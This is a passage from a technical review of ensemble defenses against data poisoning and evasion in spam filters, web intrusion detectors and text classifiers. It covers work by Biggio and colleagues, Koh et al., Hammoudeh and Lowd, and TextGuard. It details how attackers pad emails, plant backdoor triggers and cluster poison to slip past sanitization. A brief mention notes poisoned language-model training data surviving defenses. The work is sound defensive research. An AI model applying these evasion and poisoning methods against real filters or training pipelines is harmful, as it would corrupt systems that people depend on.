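Biggio and colleagues suggested that larger ensembles reduce the variance of the classification error. If so, adding members would help only against attacks that add a lot of variance, not against attacks that push the errors consistently in one direction. They offered this as a possible reason for the difference between the two tasks and left the question to future research.

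The idea draws on earlier theory from the same group. Fumera and Roli (2005), in *Dynamics of Variance Reduction in Bagging and Other Techniques Based on Randomisation*, analyzed ensembles that average members trained on bootstrap samples of one fixed training set. In simplified form, the error that the theory tries to explain is

$$E_N=B+\frac{V}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of members, $V$ is the part of the error due to random differences between bootstrap samples, and $B$ is the part that stays the same however many members there are. Experiments on real data followed the predicted effect of ensemble size quite well.

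The poison is part of the fixed training set, so any harm it does to all the members alike belongs to $B$.

The spam results are compatible with the formula. Going from 3 to 50 members cuts the variance part of the error from $V/3$ to $V/50$, so larger ensembles should do better if $V$ is large. But bagging barely helped without poison, which suggests $V$ was small until the attack increased it.

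A filter based on word counts plausibly has a small $V$ on clean data. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) compared naive Bayes, which also relies on counts, with decision trees for choosing the right meaning of a word in a text. Naive Bayes had higher bias and lower variance than the trees for many of the words tested. Bagging adds little to inflexible models of this kind, according to *Bags of Projected Nearest Neighbours* (2025).

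It is less clear why poison would make the filter more variable. For example, a good word that occurs in 33 of 3,333 legitimate emails and 7 of 6,667 spam emails has a score of about 0.1, and in most bootstrap samples its score would lie between about 0.04 and 0.20. At 10% poison, at least 278 poisoned emails also contain the word, and its score rises to about 0.79. In most bootstrap samples it would lie between 0.72 and 0.84, so it varies slightly less than before the attack. Most of the remaining variation comes from the 33 legitimate emails, because the number of poisoned emails containing the word hardly changes from sample to sample.

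If the attack does add variance, the variance more likely comes from the step that combines the word scores. Clean legitimate mail has scores near 0, where small changes in the evidence make almost no difference. Poison moves some of these scores toward the middle of the scale, where the same changes matter more. Random shifts in many separate word scores tend to cancel out, but words from the same few emails shift together when a bootstrap sample omits or repeats those emails. Members could then disagree about a borderline message, and averaging their scores would rank it more reliably. Biggio and colleagues did not measure how much the members disagreed, which would have tested the variance explanation directly.

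The web results fit the explanation less well. If larger ensembles were no better than small ones, the formula implies that $V$ was small, so a single member trained on one bootstrap sample should have done almost as well as the whole ensemble. But the ensembles clearly outperformed the single detector trained on the original data, so one member would have had to outperform it too. The theory does not explain why training on a random resample would help. A small benefit from extra members may have been hard to see on the curves, but by the formula, going from 3 to 20 members should bring more than 40% of the improvement gained by going from 1 to 3.

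The theory also does not allow a comparison between an ensemble and a classifier trained on the original training set, which is the comparison that matters for a defense. Its starting point, $N=1$, is a classifier trained on one bootstrap sample. Fumera, Roli and Serrau (2008) acknowledge this limitation in *A theoretical analysis of bagging as a linear combination of classifiers*. Bagging also does not always reduce variance. Grandvalet mentions a proof by Buja and Stuetzle that bagging increases both the variance and the squared bias of some estimates.

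The random starting values of the web models are another possible explanation. Training a hidden Markov model from different starting points can produce different models even from the same data, so averaging several could have protected against an unlucky start that made one especially easy to poison. Corona and colleagues had already found that ensembles of hidden Markov models improved detection. To separate this effect from that of resampling, bagging could be compared with the average of several models trained on all the poisoned data from different starting points. The 2011 study did not include this comparison, nor did it test a single model trained on one bootstrap sample. The explanation cannot apply to the spam classifier, which has no random starting values.

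### Tests missing from the study

Biggio and colleagues described their results as preliminary and left comparisons with other defenses outside the scope of the paper. For the spam filter, an obvious comparison was the test by Nelson and colleagues that rejects training messages that make classification worse. It might catch emails padded with up to 5,000 good words as easily as it caught the dictionary attack. A simple limit on message length might also have worked. Nelson and colleagues had also proposed adjusting the filter's thresholds to suit the training data, but AUC10% would not show any benefit from this defense because it ignores thresholds.

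For intrusion detection, the paper cites a method by Rubinstein and colleagues that uses robust statistics to limit the effect of poisoned data on a detector of unusual network traffic. The study did not compare bagging with any such method. It also used a basic version of HMM-Web, so the results do not show how much bagging would help the complete detector.

The simulated spammer knew all the good words but did not adapt the attack to bagging. Biggio and colleagues chose the number of words by its effect on the single classifier, and they selected web poison that was very effective against a single model. An attacker who knew about the ensemble could train a similar one on similar data and try different numbers of words and emails until that ensemble failed. Since all the members use the same learning algorithm and receive nearly the same share of poison, an attack that works well on one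 has a good chance of working on the others.

The study also covered only one kind of attack on each system. Both attacks were meant to cause errors across a broad range of mail or queries, and the measures averaged over the whole test set. An attack that blocks one particular email, such as a rival's bid for a contract, would hardly change AUC10%. Nelson and colleagues had shown that a well-informed attacker could keep such an email out of the inbox 90% of the time. All the poison in the spam experiment was labeled as spam, so the study did not test an attacker who gets spam into the training data labeled as legitimate mail.

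The evidence comes from one email corpus and one university web application, each split once into earlier training data and later test data. Biggio and colleagues concluded that bagging may be a defense whatever the underlying learning algorithm, but they had tried only two algorithms. They did not test random feature subsets against poisoned data.

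## Giving unusual training examples a lower chance of selection

Weighted bagging draws unusual-looking examples less often, so unlike ordinary bagging, it can lower the share of poisoned examples in each ensemble member's sample. In the 2011 study by Biggio and colleagues, it did better than ordinary bagging against both attacks, and at one setting the attack on the spam filter did no visible damage.

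### From random noise to poison

Shieh and Kamm proposed the method in *Ensembles of One Class Support Vector Machines* (2009) for one-class classification, in which the training data represent only one class and the classifier must reject everything else. Diagnosing a rare disease can be such a task, because there are many records from healthy patients and few from people with the disease. Shieh and Kamm used a type of SVM that draws a boundary around the training examples. A few outliers can stretch this boundary over large empty areas, so the classifier accepts items it should reject. Shieh and Kamm expected ordinary bagging to help little, because many bootstrap samples would still contain outliers.

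In one of Shieh and Kamm's simulations, 400 points lay along the sides of a square and 50 more were scattered at random. The boundary from weighted bagging followed the square closely. They also tried deleting the 50 points with the lowest weights and training a single classifier on the rest. This improved the boundary but left a gap in the top side of the square, where genuine points were sparse. Weighted bagging still includes such points in some samples, so the ensemble can average out the gaps.

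On three real data sets, ensembles of ten members recognized between 4.5 and 21.7 percentage points more of the genuine items than a single classifier at a false-positive rate of zero. At a rate of 10%, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.2. Shieh and Kamm then swapped a quarter of the training examples with random ones from the test data, and the gains at a rate of zero grew to between 6.2 and 27.5 points. They did not compare the ensembles with ordinary bagging, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the weights.

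*Weighted Bagging for Graph Based One-Class Classifiers* (Seguí, Igual and Vitrià, 2010) uses a classifier based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that links all the training examples. One distant outlier adds a long branch to this network. The paper's two bagging strategies reduced the influence of outliers and improved performance on real and artificially contaminated data. Neither paper covers an attacker who chooses the outliers.

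### Calculating the weights

The method needs a measure of how isolated each example is. It starts with a kernel density estimate, which adds up an example's closeness to all the examples in the data. Biggio and colleagues measured closeness with the Gaussian kernel

$$k(x_i,x_j)=e^{-\gamma\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 as they move apart. The larger the parameter $\gamma$, the faster closeness falls with distance.

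Shieh and Kamm compared the density at each example with a leave-one-out estimate, which omits the example's own contribution. They did not use the density itself as a weight because density estimates are unreliable when there are many features.

1. Give each of the $n$ examples the weight $w_i=1/n$.
2. For each example, calculate the density $f(x_i)=c\sum_j w_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$, where $c$ is a constant, and the leave-one-out density $g(x_i)$, which is the same sum without the term $j=i$.
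3. Add $\log\big(f(x_i)/g(x_i)\big)$ to each weight. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle or a set number of updates is complete. Shieh and Kamm used five.
4. Replace each weight by its inverse, then divide by the sum of all the inverses so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Carry out bagging as usual, but with these weights as the probabilities of drawing each example.

The constant cancels in step 3, and an example's closeness to itself is 1, so the amount added is

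$$\log\left(1+\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}\right).$$

An example in a crowded area has a large sum in the denominator, so its weight barely grows. An isolated example's weight grows a lot, which is why step 4 inverts the weights. These formulas follow the 2011 study. Shieh and Kamm instead print example $i$'s own weight inside the sums, where it would cancel out and make every update the same.

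With 12,500 training emails, there are about 78 million pairs to compare. Biggio and colleagues saved time by estimating the density from 50 randomly chosen spam emails, and from 50 training examples in the web experiment. They reported that this shortcut did not significantly affect the weights. They did not explain how the leave-one-out step worked for examples outside the 50, which have no contribution to remove unless it is first added. A sample of 50 can also miss entire types of genuine spam. A campaign that accounts for 1% of all spam has about a 60% chance of being absent from the sample.

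### Results at different values of gamma

By default, Biggio and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 divided by the number of features. The spam filter had 20,000 features, so its default was 0.00005. They also tried 0.001, 0.00001 and 0.000001. At 0.001, performance did not fall as the amount of poison increased, and they concluded that the weighting had completely removed the poison from the training data. At 0.000001, weighted bagging performed much like ordinary bagging.

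Simple arithmetic explains both results. The filter recorded only whether each word was present, so the squared distance between two emails is the number of words that appear in only one of them. Suppose two ordinary spam emails differ in 200 words, and an email padded with thousands of good words differs from an ordinary one in 5,000. An email with only 50 added words would differ in about 250. The table gives the closeness at each distance. It also shows how often weighted bagging would draw the poisoned email relative to an ordinary one, after five updates with 50 ordinary emails as the reference sample.

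| $\gamma$ | Closeness at 200 words | Closeness at 5,000 words | Closeness at 250 words | Relative chance, heavily padded email | Relative chance, 50 added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.819 | 0.007 | 0.779 | 0.5% | 89% |
| 0.00005 | 0.990 | 0.779 | 0.988 | 57% | 99% |
| 0.00001 | 0.998 | 0.951 | 0.998 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.000001 | 0.9998 | 0.995 | 0.9998 | 99% | almost 100% |

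At the smallest value, the method treats all emails as equally close to one another, so it gives them nearly equal weights and reduces to ordinary bagging. The default value has an intermediate effect, lowering the poisoned share of each sample from 20% to about 12.5% if all ordinary emails have the same weight.

At 0.001, each member would receive about 15 poisoned draws instead of 2,500. Some poisoned emails would remain in the samples, but too few to matter much. Biggio and colleagues inferred from the filter's steady performance that the poison was gone, but did not report how many poisoned emails the members received.

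The researchers found the successful value, 20 times the default, by testing the filter on data they had poisoned themselves. An operator could do the same with a simulated attack, but the best value for that simulation might not suit the real attack.

In the web experiment, the default was 1/205, or about 0.005, because there were 205 features, each recording whether a query contained a particular pair of neighboring symbols. Biggio and colleagues also tried 0.0025 and 0.0005. The larger the value, the more slowly performance fell as the amount of poison increased. They tested no values above the default, so a larger one might have worked even better.

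The web experiment gave weighted bagging an advantage because the density estimate's features included the symbol pairs that distinguished the poison from legitimate queries. The researchers had compiled the list of pairs partly from the intrusions, which were all in the test data and would not have been available to an operator in advance.

### When weighting makes an ensemble worse

Weighted bagging can do worse than ordinary bagging even on unpoisoned data. According to Biggio and colleagues, this happens when the weights vary widely within a class, because the samples then no longer reflect the real mix of examples.

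A $\gamma$ that is too large can have this effect. Suppose a short spam email differs from the reference emails in 100 words, and a long but genuine newsletter-style spam email differs from them in 600. With $\gamma=0.001$, one update makes the filter draw the long email about 1.6 times less often than the short one. With $\gamma=0.01$, the factor is about 42, and most members would learn very little about long spam.

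The method worked well in the spam experiment because the padded emails were much further away than an ordinary email was likely to be, so some values of $\gamma$ could suppress them and leave the rest almost unaffected. The range of such values shrinks as an attacker's emails become more like ordinary mail.

### Whether poison has to be unusual

Biggio and colleagues treated poisoned examples as outliers partly because an attacker who controls little of the training data needs each example to have a large effect. They also argued that poisoned examples have to differ from the rest of their class to move the classifier away from a correct model of that class.

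Later experiments confirm this for attackers who ignore the risk of detection. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues studied attacks that choose examples to do the most damage to a linear classifier. These examples were so different from genuine ones that removing outliers before training greatly reduced the harm. But the filter was much less effective against an attacker who only changed the labels of ordinary examples. Label changes did less damage than the chosen examples when the classifier was undefended, but more when the filter was used.

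Attackers who plan for the filter can do even better. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked a linear SVM trained on 4,137 emails from the public Enron corpus. The defender used one of five filters, each discarding the most unusual 5% of each class. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24%, whichever filter the defender used.

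One filter discarded emails that were far from their five nearest neighbors. Koh and colleagues evaded it by placing poisoned emails close together, so that they were one another's neighbors. They also proved that, for this kind of classifier and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned points, one in each class, repeated as often as necessary. Another filter measured each email's distance from the average of its class, which a small group of emails can't move far. Koh and colleagues attacked that filter by searching for the most harmful emails within the permitted distance.

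The density estimate in weighted bagging can resemble either filter, depending on $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is large, only near neighbors contribute to the estimate. When $\gamma$ is small, closeness is approximately $1-\gamma d$, where $d$ is the squared distance, so the estimate depends only on how far an example is from the average. Both ways of evading detection are therefore relevant to weighted bagging, although Koh and colleagues did not test that method.

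The attacker simulated in 2011 did not make the poisoned emails similar to one another. Two poisoned emails that each contain 5,000 words chosen at random from 20,000 share only about 1,250 words, so they are even further from each other than from ordinary mail. An attacker could instead put the same 5,000 words in every poisoned email. These emails would then differ from one another in only about 200 words, and some would probably be among the 50 reference emails.

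If a third of the original training emails were legitimate, about 7 of the 50 reference emails would be poisoned at the 10% level and 14 at the 20% level. Even with $\gamma=0.001$, weighting would then reduce 10% poison only to about 2% and 20% poison only to about 9%. This attack would corrupt a quarter of the filter's vocabulary instead of all of it, but it would change those words' scores more.

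The Enron result only partly applies to the 2011 spam filter. Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test emails and the defender's training procedure, and who could add poison under either label. The 2011 spammer could add only emails labeled as spam. An SVM's boundary can also depend heavily on a few examples, whereas one email in a word-count filter changes only the counts of the words it contains.

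### The cost of poisoning more subtly

Biggio and colleagues noted that an attacker could avoid standing out by adding only a few good words to each email, but argued that this would require controlling a much larger share of the training data, which might not be feasible.

The reply is convincing for the simulated attack. At 20% poison, the spammer inserted up to 5,000 words into each of 2,500 emails, or up to 12.5 million words in total. Inserting that many at 50 words per email would take 250,000 emails, 25 times the size of the original training set. Even those emails would not do the same damage, because the filter's word scores depend on the fraction of spam that contains a word. If all 20,000 features were good words and the attacker chose 50 at random for each email, each word would be added to only 0.25% of the poisoned emails. The attack could therefore raise the fraction of spam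 containing a given word by at most 0.25 percentage points.

The reply fails against the narrower attack that Nelson and colleagues described, which targets one particular email whose words the attacker can partly guess. The attacker could put the same 50 words in every poisoned email. With 204 of these emails, 2% of the training set, each word would appear in at least 3% of the training spam. Any of these words that appeared in a smaller share of legitimate mail would then count as a sign of spam. Weighted bagging would hardly reduce the effect, because it would draw the poisoned emails at least 89% as often as ordinary ones at every value of $\gamma$ tested.

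*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) examined the same trade-off for models that predict numbers. The attacker could choose how much damage to give up for a lower risk of detection. Keeping poisoned points close to the clean data made each one less harmful, so the attacker needed more of them, as Biggio and colleagues had argued. But Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that adding more points may be easy. If a company collects data from many sensors of the same model, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the others. Spammers can also easily send extra emails.

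In those experiments, most defenses tested against the stealthiest attacks left predictions worse than they were with no defense. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly selects the training points that best fit the current model and retrains on them. In a simulated example, it discarded several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. Weighted bagging could fail in a similar way by drawing rare genuine emails less often while leaving the poisoned emails' chances of selection almost unchanged.

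*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned text used to train language models can look ordinary enough to survive 11 kinds of defense applied to the data. But most of the paper's data sets contained only poisoned examples, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The result is therefore weak evidence about a spam filter whose training data is 10% poisoned.

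Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that teach a classifier to make a chosen error whenever an input contains a secret mark. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, they proved that if such an attack is effective under their definition, a statistical test can distinguish the poisoned data from clean data better than guessing. The test is meant for a data source that was clean at some earlier time. Weighted bagging has no clean data to use, so it can only compare each example with a training set that may already contain poison.

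## Training each member on a random subset of the features

The random subspace method varies the features, rather than the examples, each member receives. In security, researchers first studied it as a defense against test-time attacks, aiming to stop a filter from depending too heavily on a few words.

### Spreading the weight over more words

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight. In a spam filter, the feature $x_i$ is 1 if an email contains a certain word and 0 if it doesn't. The filter calculates the score

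$$g(x)=w_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i$$

and labels the email as spam if the score is positive. Learning algorithms give the largest weights to the words that best separate the two classes in the training data. A spammer who guesses some of these words can misspell the ones typical of spam and add the ones typical of legitimate mail, and may not have to change anything else.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading the weight more evenly across words, so that the spammer has to change more of them. One of their methods trains several linear filters on the same emails, each with a different random subset of the words, and averages their weights. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that this is almost the same as the random subspace method. The averaged filter is a single linear filter, so it classifies mail as fast as any other linear filter.

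Suppose a filter gives three spam words weights of 6, 3 and 1, and blocks any email that scores more than 5. An email with all three words scores 10. If the spammer misspells the first word, the score drops to 4 and the email gets through.

We can instead train three filters, each without one of the words. When the strongest word is missing, the learning algorithm relies more on the other two and might give them weights of 5 and 3. Without the second word, the remaining weights might be 7 and 2, and without the third, 6 and 4. Counting each missing word as zero, the average weights are about 4.3, 3 and 1.7. The email now scores 9, and misspelling the first word leaves 4.7, which is still more than half, so the spammer has to change a second word.

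To measure evenness, Kolcz and Teo sorted the weights by absolute value, from $|w_{(1)}|$ down to $|w_{(n)}|$, and calculated the share of the total that belongs to the $k$ largest:

$$F(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|w_{(i)}|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}|w_j|}.$$

Biggio and colleagues condensed this into one number:

$$E=\frac{2}{n-1}\left[n-\sum_{k=1}^{n}F(k)\right].$$

$E$ is 0 if one feature has all the weight and 1 if all the weights are equal. For weights of 6, 3 and 1, the values of $F$ are 0.6, 0.9 and 1, so $E=3-2.5=0.5$. For the averaged filter, $E$ is about 0.70.

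### The 2010 experiments

In their 2010 journal article, Biggio and colleagues compared single linear filters with ensembles built by the random subspace method and by bagging. They trained on the first 20,000 TREC 2007 emails, in order of arrival, and tested on the next 20,000. The filters used 20,000 words as features and were either SVMs or logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability that the email is spam. The ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members. In the random subspace method, each member used 30, 50 or 80% of the words, and in bagging, each member trained on a sample 30, 50 or 100% of the size of the training set.

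A second experiment used SpamAssassin, which runs hundreds of yes-or-no tests on each email and adds up the weights of those that are positive. One test might look for a typical spam word, another for a malformed header known to come from spam software. Biggio and colleagues kept the 549 tests that were positive for at least one email and used the same two algorithms to learn their weights. They also tried SpamAssassin's default weights, which its developers adjust by hand because they don't consider learned weights reliable enough.

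The strongest simulated attacker knew the weight of every feature. It removed spam features that were present and added legitimate features that were absent, starting with the largest weights, up to a set number of changes. A second attacker had a partly wrong ranking of the features, and a third changed them in random order. All three knew which features counted toward spam and which counted against it. The strongest attacker needed fewer than 20 changes per email to lower the AUC10% of the logistic regression text filters from over 0.099 to 0.08, while the second needed more than 60 and the third more than 400.

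All three attackers altered only the spam in the test set, so the results concern test-time attacks and not poisoning.

The table gives the evenness of the weights and the AUC10% without an attack. All its ensembles have 20 members, and the bagged ones use full-size samples.

| Filter | Text: AUC10% | Text: $E$ | SpamAssassin: AUC10% | SpamAssassin: $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single | 0.0994 | 0.309 | 0.0984 | 0.200 |
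| With 30% of features | 0.0996 | 0.335 | 0.0977 | 0.287 |
| With 80% of features | 0.0996 | 0.342 | 0.0982 | 0.231 |
| With bagging | 0.0997 | 0.345 | 0.0983 | 0.206 |
| SVM, single | 0.0993 | 0.233 | 0.0983 | 0.147 |
| With 30% of features | 0.0992 | 0.251 | 0.0968 | 0.434 |
| With 80% of features | 0.0994 | 0.238 | 0.0982 | 0.207 |
| With bagging | 0.0996 | 0.252 | 0.0985 | 0.162 |
| SpamAssassin's default weights | – | – | 0.0974 | 0.601 |

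On the text filters, bagging always improved robustness against the strongest attacker. Random feature subsets helped logistic regression slightly with 10 or 20 members, but not with five. They never helped the SVM against this attacker.

Ensembles of five members, each trained on 30% of the words, had less even weights than a single filter, with an $E$ of 0.258 for logistic regression and 0.192 for the SVM. Much of this is probably because some words were left out of every subset by chance. A given word is missing from all five subsets with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%, so about 3,400 of the 20,000 words would get no weight. With 20 members, only about 16 words would be expected to get none.

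Robustness usually rose with evenness, but evenness alone did not guarantee it. Among the text filters, the SVM ensemble whose members each used 30% of the words had almost the same $E$ as the bagged SVM ensemble, yet only bagging made the SVM more robust. $E$ does not measure how far a typical spam email is above the threshold, which also affects how many words the spammer has to change.

The order reversed on SpamAssassin, where feature subsets almost always improved robustness against the strongest attacker and bagged ensembles did about as well as the single classifiers. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to nine tests, based on SpamAssassin's built-in text classifier, that separated spam from legitimate mail far better than the other tests did. A single classifier gives these nine tests most of the weight, and so does every bagged member, because bagging keeps all the features. If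 each member got a random 30% of the features, nearly half of the members would have two or fewer of the nine tests and would have to rely on others, while at 80% almost none would. This fits the finding that ensembles with smaller subsets had higher evenness.

The more even weights made the filter less accurate without an attack. The SVM ensemble with 30% of the features detected 96.8% of spam on average over false-positive rates up to 10%, compared with 98.3% for the single SVM. The default weights also traded some accuracy for evenness, and were much more robust against the strongest attacker than the single classifiers or the bagged ensembles. Feature subsets matched the default weights when the attacker changed many features, and sometimes did better.

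However, SpamAssassin's default weights were no better than the learned ones against the partly informed attacker, and they were worse against the random attacker. This is probably because an attacker who doesn't know which features have the largest weights can't make good use of uneven weights.

Choosing a regularizer (a penalty on the weights during training) to suit the type of attack can also make a linear filter harder to evade. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* reports drastic improvements from this method. Using fewer features is not a substitute for averaging over many subsets. According to Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), preliminary results suggest that selecting one reduced set of features can make a classifier easier to evade.

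### How many members a poisoned word reaches

With the random subspace method, every member trains on every poisoned example, so a member can avoid the poison only if its subset leaves out the features through which the poison works. If there are $d$ such features and each member uses a fraction $q$ of all the features, the probability that a member misses all of them is about

$$(1-q)^d.$$

For members with half the features, this is $0.5^d$. The table gives the expected share of members that are trained on none of the poisoned features. The last column shows how many features can be poisoned with these members still in the majority.

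| Features per member | 1 poisoned | 2 poisoned | 10 poisoned | 50 poisoned | Majority up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% | almost 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 2.8% | almost 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% | 6 |
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 68 |

This defense works best against an attack that uses a single word. Suppose an attacker wants a spam filter to accept any email that contains the word "zephyr", and gets spam emails with that word into the training data labeled as legitimate. This is called a backdoor attack, and the word is its trigger. Members without "zephyr" among their features can't learn to associate it with legitimate mail, and the word doesn't affect their predictions on later emails. If each member is trained on a random 30% of the words, about 70% of the members don't have "zephyr" as a feature,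 however many poisoned emails the attacker sends.

But these members still train on spam with the wrong label. If the poisoned emails also contain ordinary spam words such as "pills", members that use those words will learn to treat them as less suspicious. The attack therefore works through other features as well as the trigger, unless the attacker uses emails that really are legitimate.

Averaging also gives less protection than voting. If 30% of the linear filters give the trigger a weight of −10 and the others don't use it, its weight in the averaged filter is −3. That may be enough to get a spam email through, even though 70% of the members would still block it.

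The good-word attack that Biggio and colleagues tested in 2011 is the opposite case, because it put up to 5,000 of the filter's 20,000 words in each poisoned email. With all 5,000 in an email, a member trained on half the filter's words would still receive about 2,500 of the attack's words, and the chance that it receives none is about $10^{-1505}$.

Random feature subsets help the filter in that study even less, because Robinson's method calculates each word's score separately. Leaving out other words doesn't change the score, so every member that uses a poisoned word gives it the same corrupted score as a single filter would. On average, each member keeps half of the corrupted words and half of the uncorrupted ones, so the proportion of corrupted words stays the same.

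Smaller subsets protect against more poisoned words but soon make the members useless. If an email contains 150 of the 20,000 words, a member trained on 1% of the words could use only 1.5 of them on average, and in about 22% of such emails it could use none.

### Giving each feature to one member

Random subsets overlap unpredictably. If 25 members each train on a random 4% of the words, a given word is in one subset on average, but about 8% of words are in three or more. An attacker who knows the subsets can choose those words.

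Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, removed the overlap. Their method, feature partition aggregation, gives each feature to exactly one member, so changing one feature can affect only one vote. If the winning class has $N_1$ votes and the runner-up has $N_2$, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same as long as the attacker changes no more than

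$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

features. Here $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Changing one vote narrows the gap by two, which is why the formula divides by two. If 25 members vote 18 to 7, the prediction is safe against changes to any five features. After five votes switch sides, the result is still 13 to 12.

The guarantee covers poisoning, test-time attacks and combinations of the two. The attacker may change the chosen features in every training example and in the item to be classified, and a feature changed in both places counts only once. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a network in which each sensor supplies one feature. An attacker who takes over one sensor can corrupt that feature in every training example, so a defense that assumes most examples are clean doesn't help.

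The main guarantee assumes that the attacker can't change the training labels and that the number of training examples stays the same. An extension gives each label to only one member, so a changed label also affects at most one vote. The main guarantee doesn't cover a spammer who sends new emails, because each new email adds an example to every member's training data.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two image collections, the MNIST digits and CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The features were the pixels. They also used two tables of measurements, Weather for predicting temperatures and Ames for predicting house prices. A temperature prediction counted as correct if it was within 3°C of the true value, and a price prediction if it was within 15%. The fourth column gives the number of changed features that at least half of all test predictions could withstand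 while remaining correct.

| Data set | Features | Members | Changed features withstood | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at a weaker guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 1,024 | 115 | 13 | 62.4% | 75.0% (10 features) |
| MNIST | 784 | 60 | 12 | 87.2% | 96.1% (10 features) |
| Weather | 128 | 21 | 4 | 76.1% | 85.3% (1 feature) |
| Ames | 352 | 21 | 3 | 65.5% | 84.6% (1 feature) |

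Even a few features can amount to many changed values, because the attacker can change each one throughout the training set. In a CIFAR10 test with 180 members, 41% of predictions were correct and safe against changes to 25 pixels. Across 50,000 training images, that is up to 1.25 million changed pixels.

A stronger guarantee requires more members, each with fewer features. On CIFAR10, each of the 115 members had only about nine pixels per image. Dividing the features also loses information about combinations. If "free" is suspicious only when "prize" appears in the same email, and the two words go to different members, no member can learn that pattern.

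Hammoudeh and Lowd found that, for images, giving each member pixels spread regularly across the picture worked better than dividing the pixels at random. On CIFAR10, the share of predictions that were both correct and guaranteed rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. For the tables of measurements, neither approach was consistently better. Letting the members' features overlap sometimes did slightly better than a random division without overlap, but often did worse than a planned one. Finding the best guarantee for overlapping features is also computationally hard in general.

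The image results used a run-off instead of a simple vote. The first round finds the two leading classes, and every member chooses between them in the second. With the run-off, the ensemble withstood changes to 13 pixels instead of 11 on CIFAR10, and 12 instead of 9 on MNIST. A run-off wouldn't help a spam filter, because with only two classes it is the same as the original vote.

The main comparison was with randomized ablation, in which a single model classifies many copies of an item, each with a different random set of features masked, and a vote among the results decides the prediction. According to *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026), many recent security applications of random subsets work this way, including some that protect language models from prompts designed to make them produce harmful answers. The best version of randomized ablation withstood changes to 10 pixels on both image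 collections and to one feature on both tables, but its guarantee covers only test-time attacks. It also needs up to 100,000 runs of the model for each prediction, whereas feature partition aggregation runs each member once.

### Dividing the words of a text

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to defend text classifiers against backdoor attacks. A hash function, which always turns the same word into the same number, assigns each word to one of a few groups. Each member trains on only one group's words from all the texts, so a trigger word reaches only one member. The members also receive their words in a standard order, which prevents an attacker from using word order as a trigger.

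With $m$ members, the guarantee fails completely once the trigger has more than $(m-1)/2$ words. Texts are short, so $m$ must be small. In HSOL, a collection of toxic and harmless texts, the average text has about 14 words, so each of seven members gets about two.

Pei and colleagues assumed that the attacker had inserted a trigger into 10% of the HSOL training texts and labeled those texts toxic. With an ensemble of seven members, they could guarantee correct answers for 56% of harmless test texts against a one-word trigger, 32% against two words and 12% against three. Without a defense, a one-word trigger made the classifier mislabel nearly all of these texts.

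The wrong labels reduced accuracy even without the trigger. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the training texts, the ensemble correctly classified 76% of the harmless test texts that had no trigger. At 30% poison, it classified only 39% correctly. TextGuard guarantees only that inserting the trigger won't change the answer relative to an ensemble trained on the same wrong labels.

For a one-word trigger, dividing the words among members worked much better than dividing the examples. With 1% of the HSOL training texts poisoned, the best TextGuard ensemble guaranteed correct answers for 62% of the harmless test texts, compared with 5% for bagging and 12% for a method that gives each training example to one member. One percent of the training set is about 58 texts, so the latter method would need at least 116 members to keep most of them free of poisoned examples. TextGuard's guarantee depends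 instead on the number of trigger words, so an attacker who can add only a few messages but fill each with thousands of words, as in the good-word attack, would easily defeat it.

*Guarding the Gate* (2024) adapts the approach to image classifiers that first identify named concepts, such as "olive eyes", and then use them to choose a class. It groups concepts by similarity of meaning instead of by a hash function, trains one member on each group and takes a majority vote.

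Pei and colleagues also tested a version of TextGuard that is more accurate but has no guarantee. Its members read whole test texts, and during training it divides only the words that look like possible triggers. On HSOL with 10% poison, it reduced the success rate of an attack that inserts a fixed sentence from 100% to 10%. It reduced the success rate of an attack that rewrites whole texts to follow a particular sentence structure only from 98% to 44%. When the attacker poisoned 30% of the training texts, the rewriting attack succeeded 61% of the time.

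## When shared training data makes the members fail together

A majority vote corrects one member's mistake only if most of the other members get the same item right. A standard example from Dietterich (2000), *Ensemble methods in machine learning*, has 21 classifiers that are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, 11 or more of them are wrong together on only about 2.6% of items. If they are all wrong on the same items, the vote is also wrong 30% of the time.

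Most ensembles fall in between. Suppose all 21 members misclassify the same 10% of emails for a common reason. On the other emails, each member errs independently 22% of the time, so it is still wrong on about 30% overall. The vote is wrong on about 10.2% of emails, and adding members cannot bring that below 10%.

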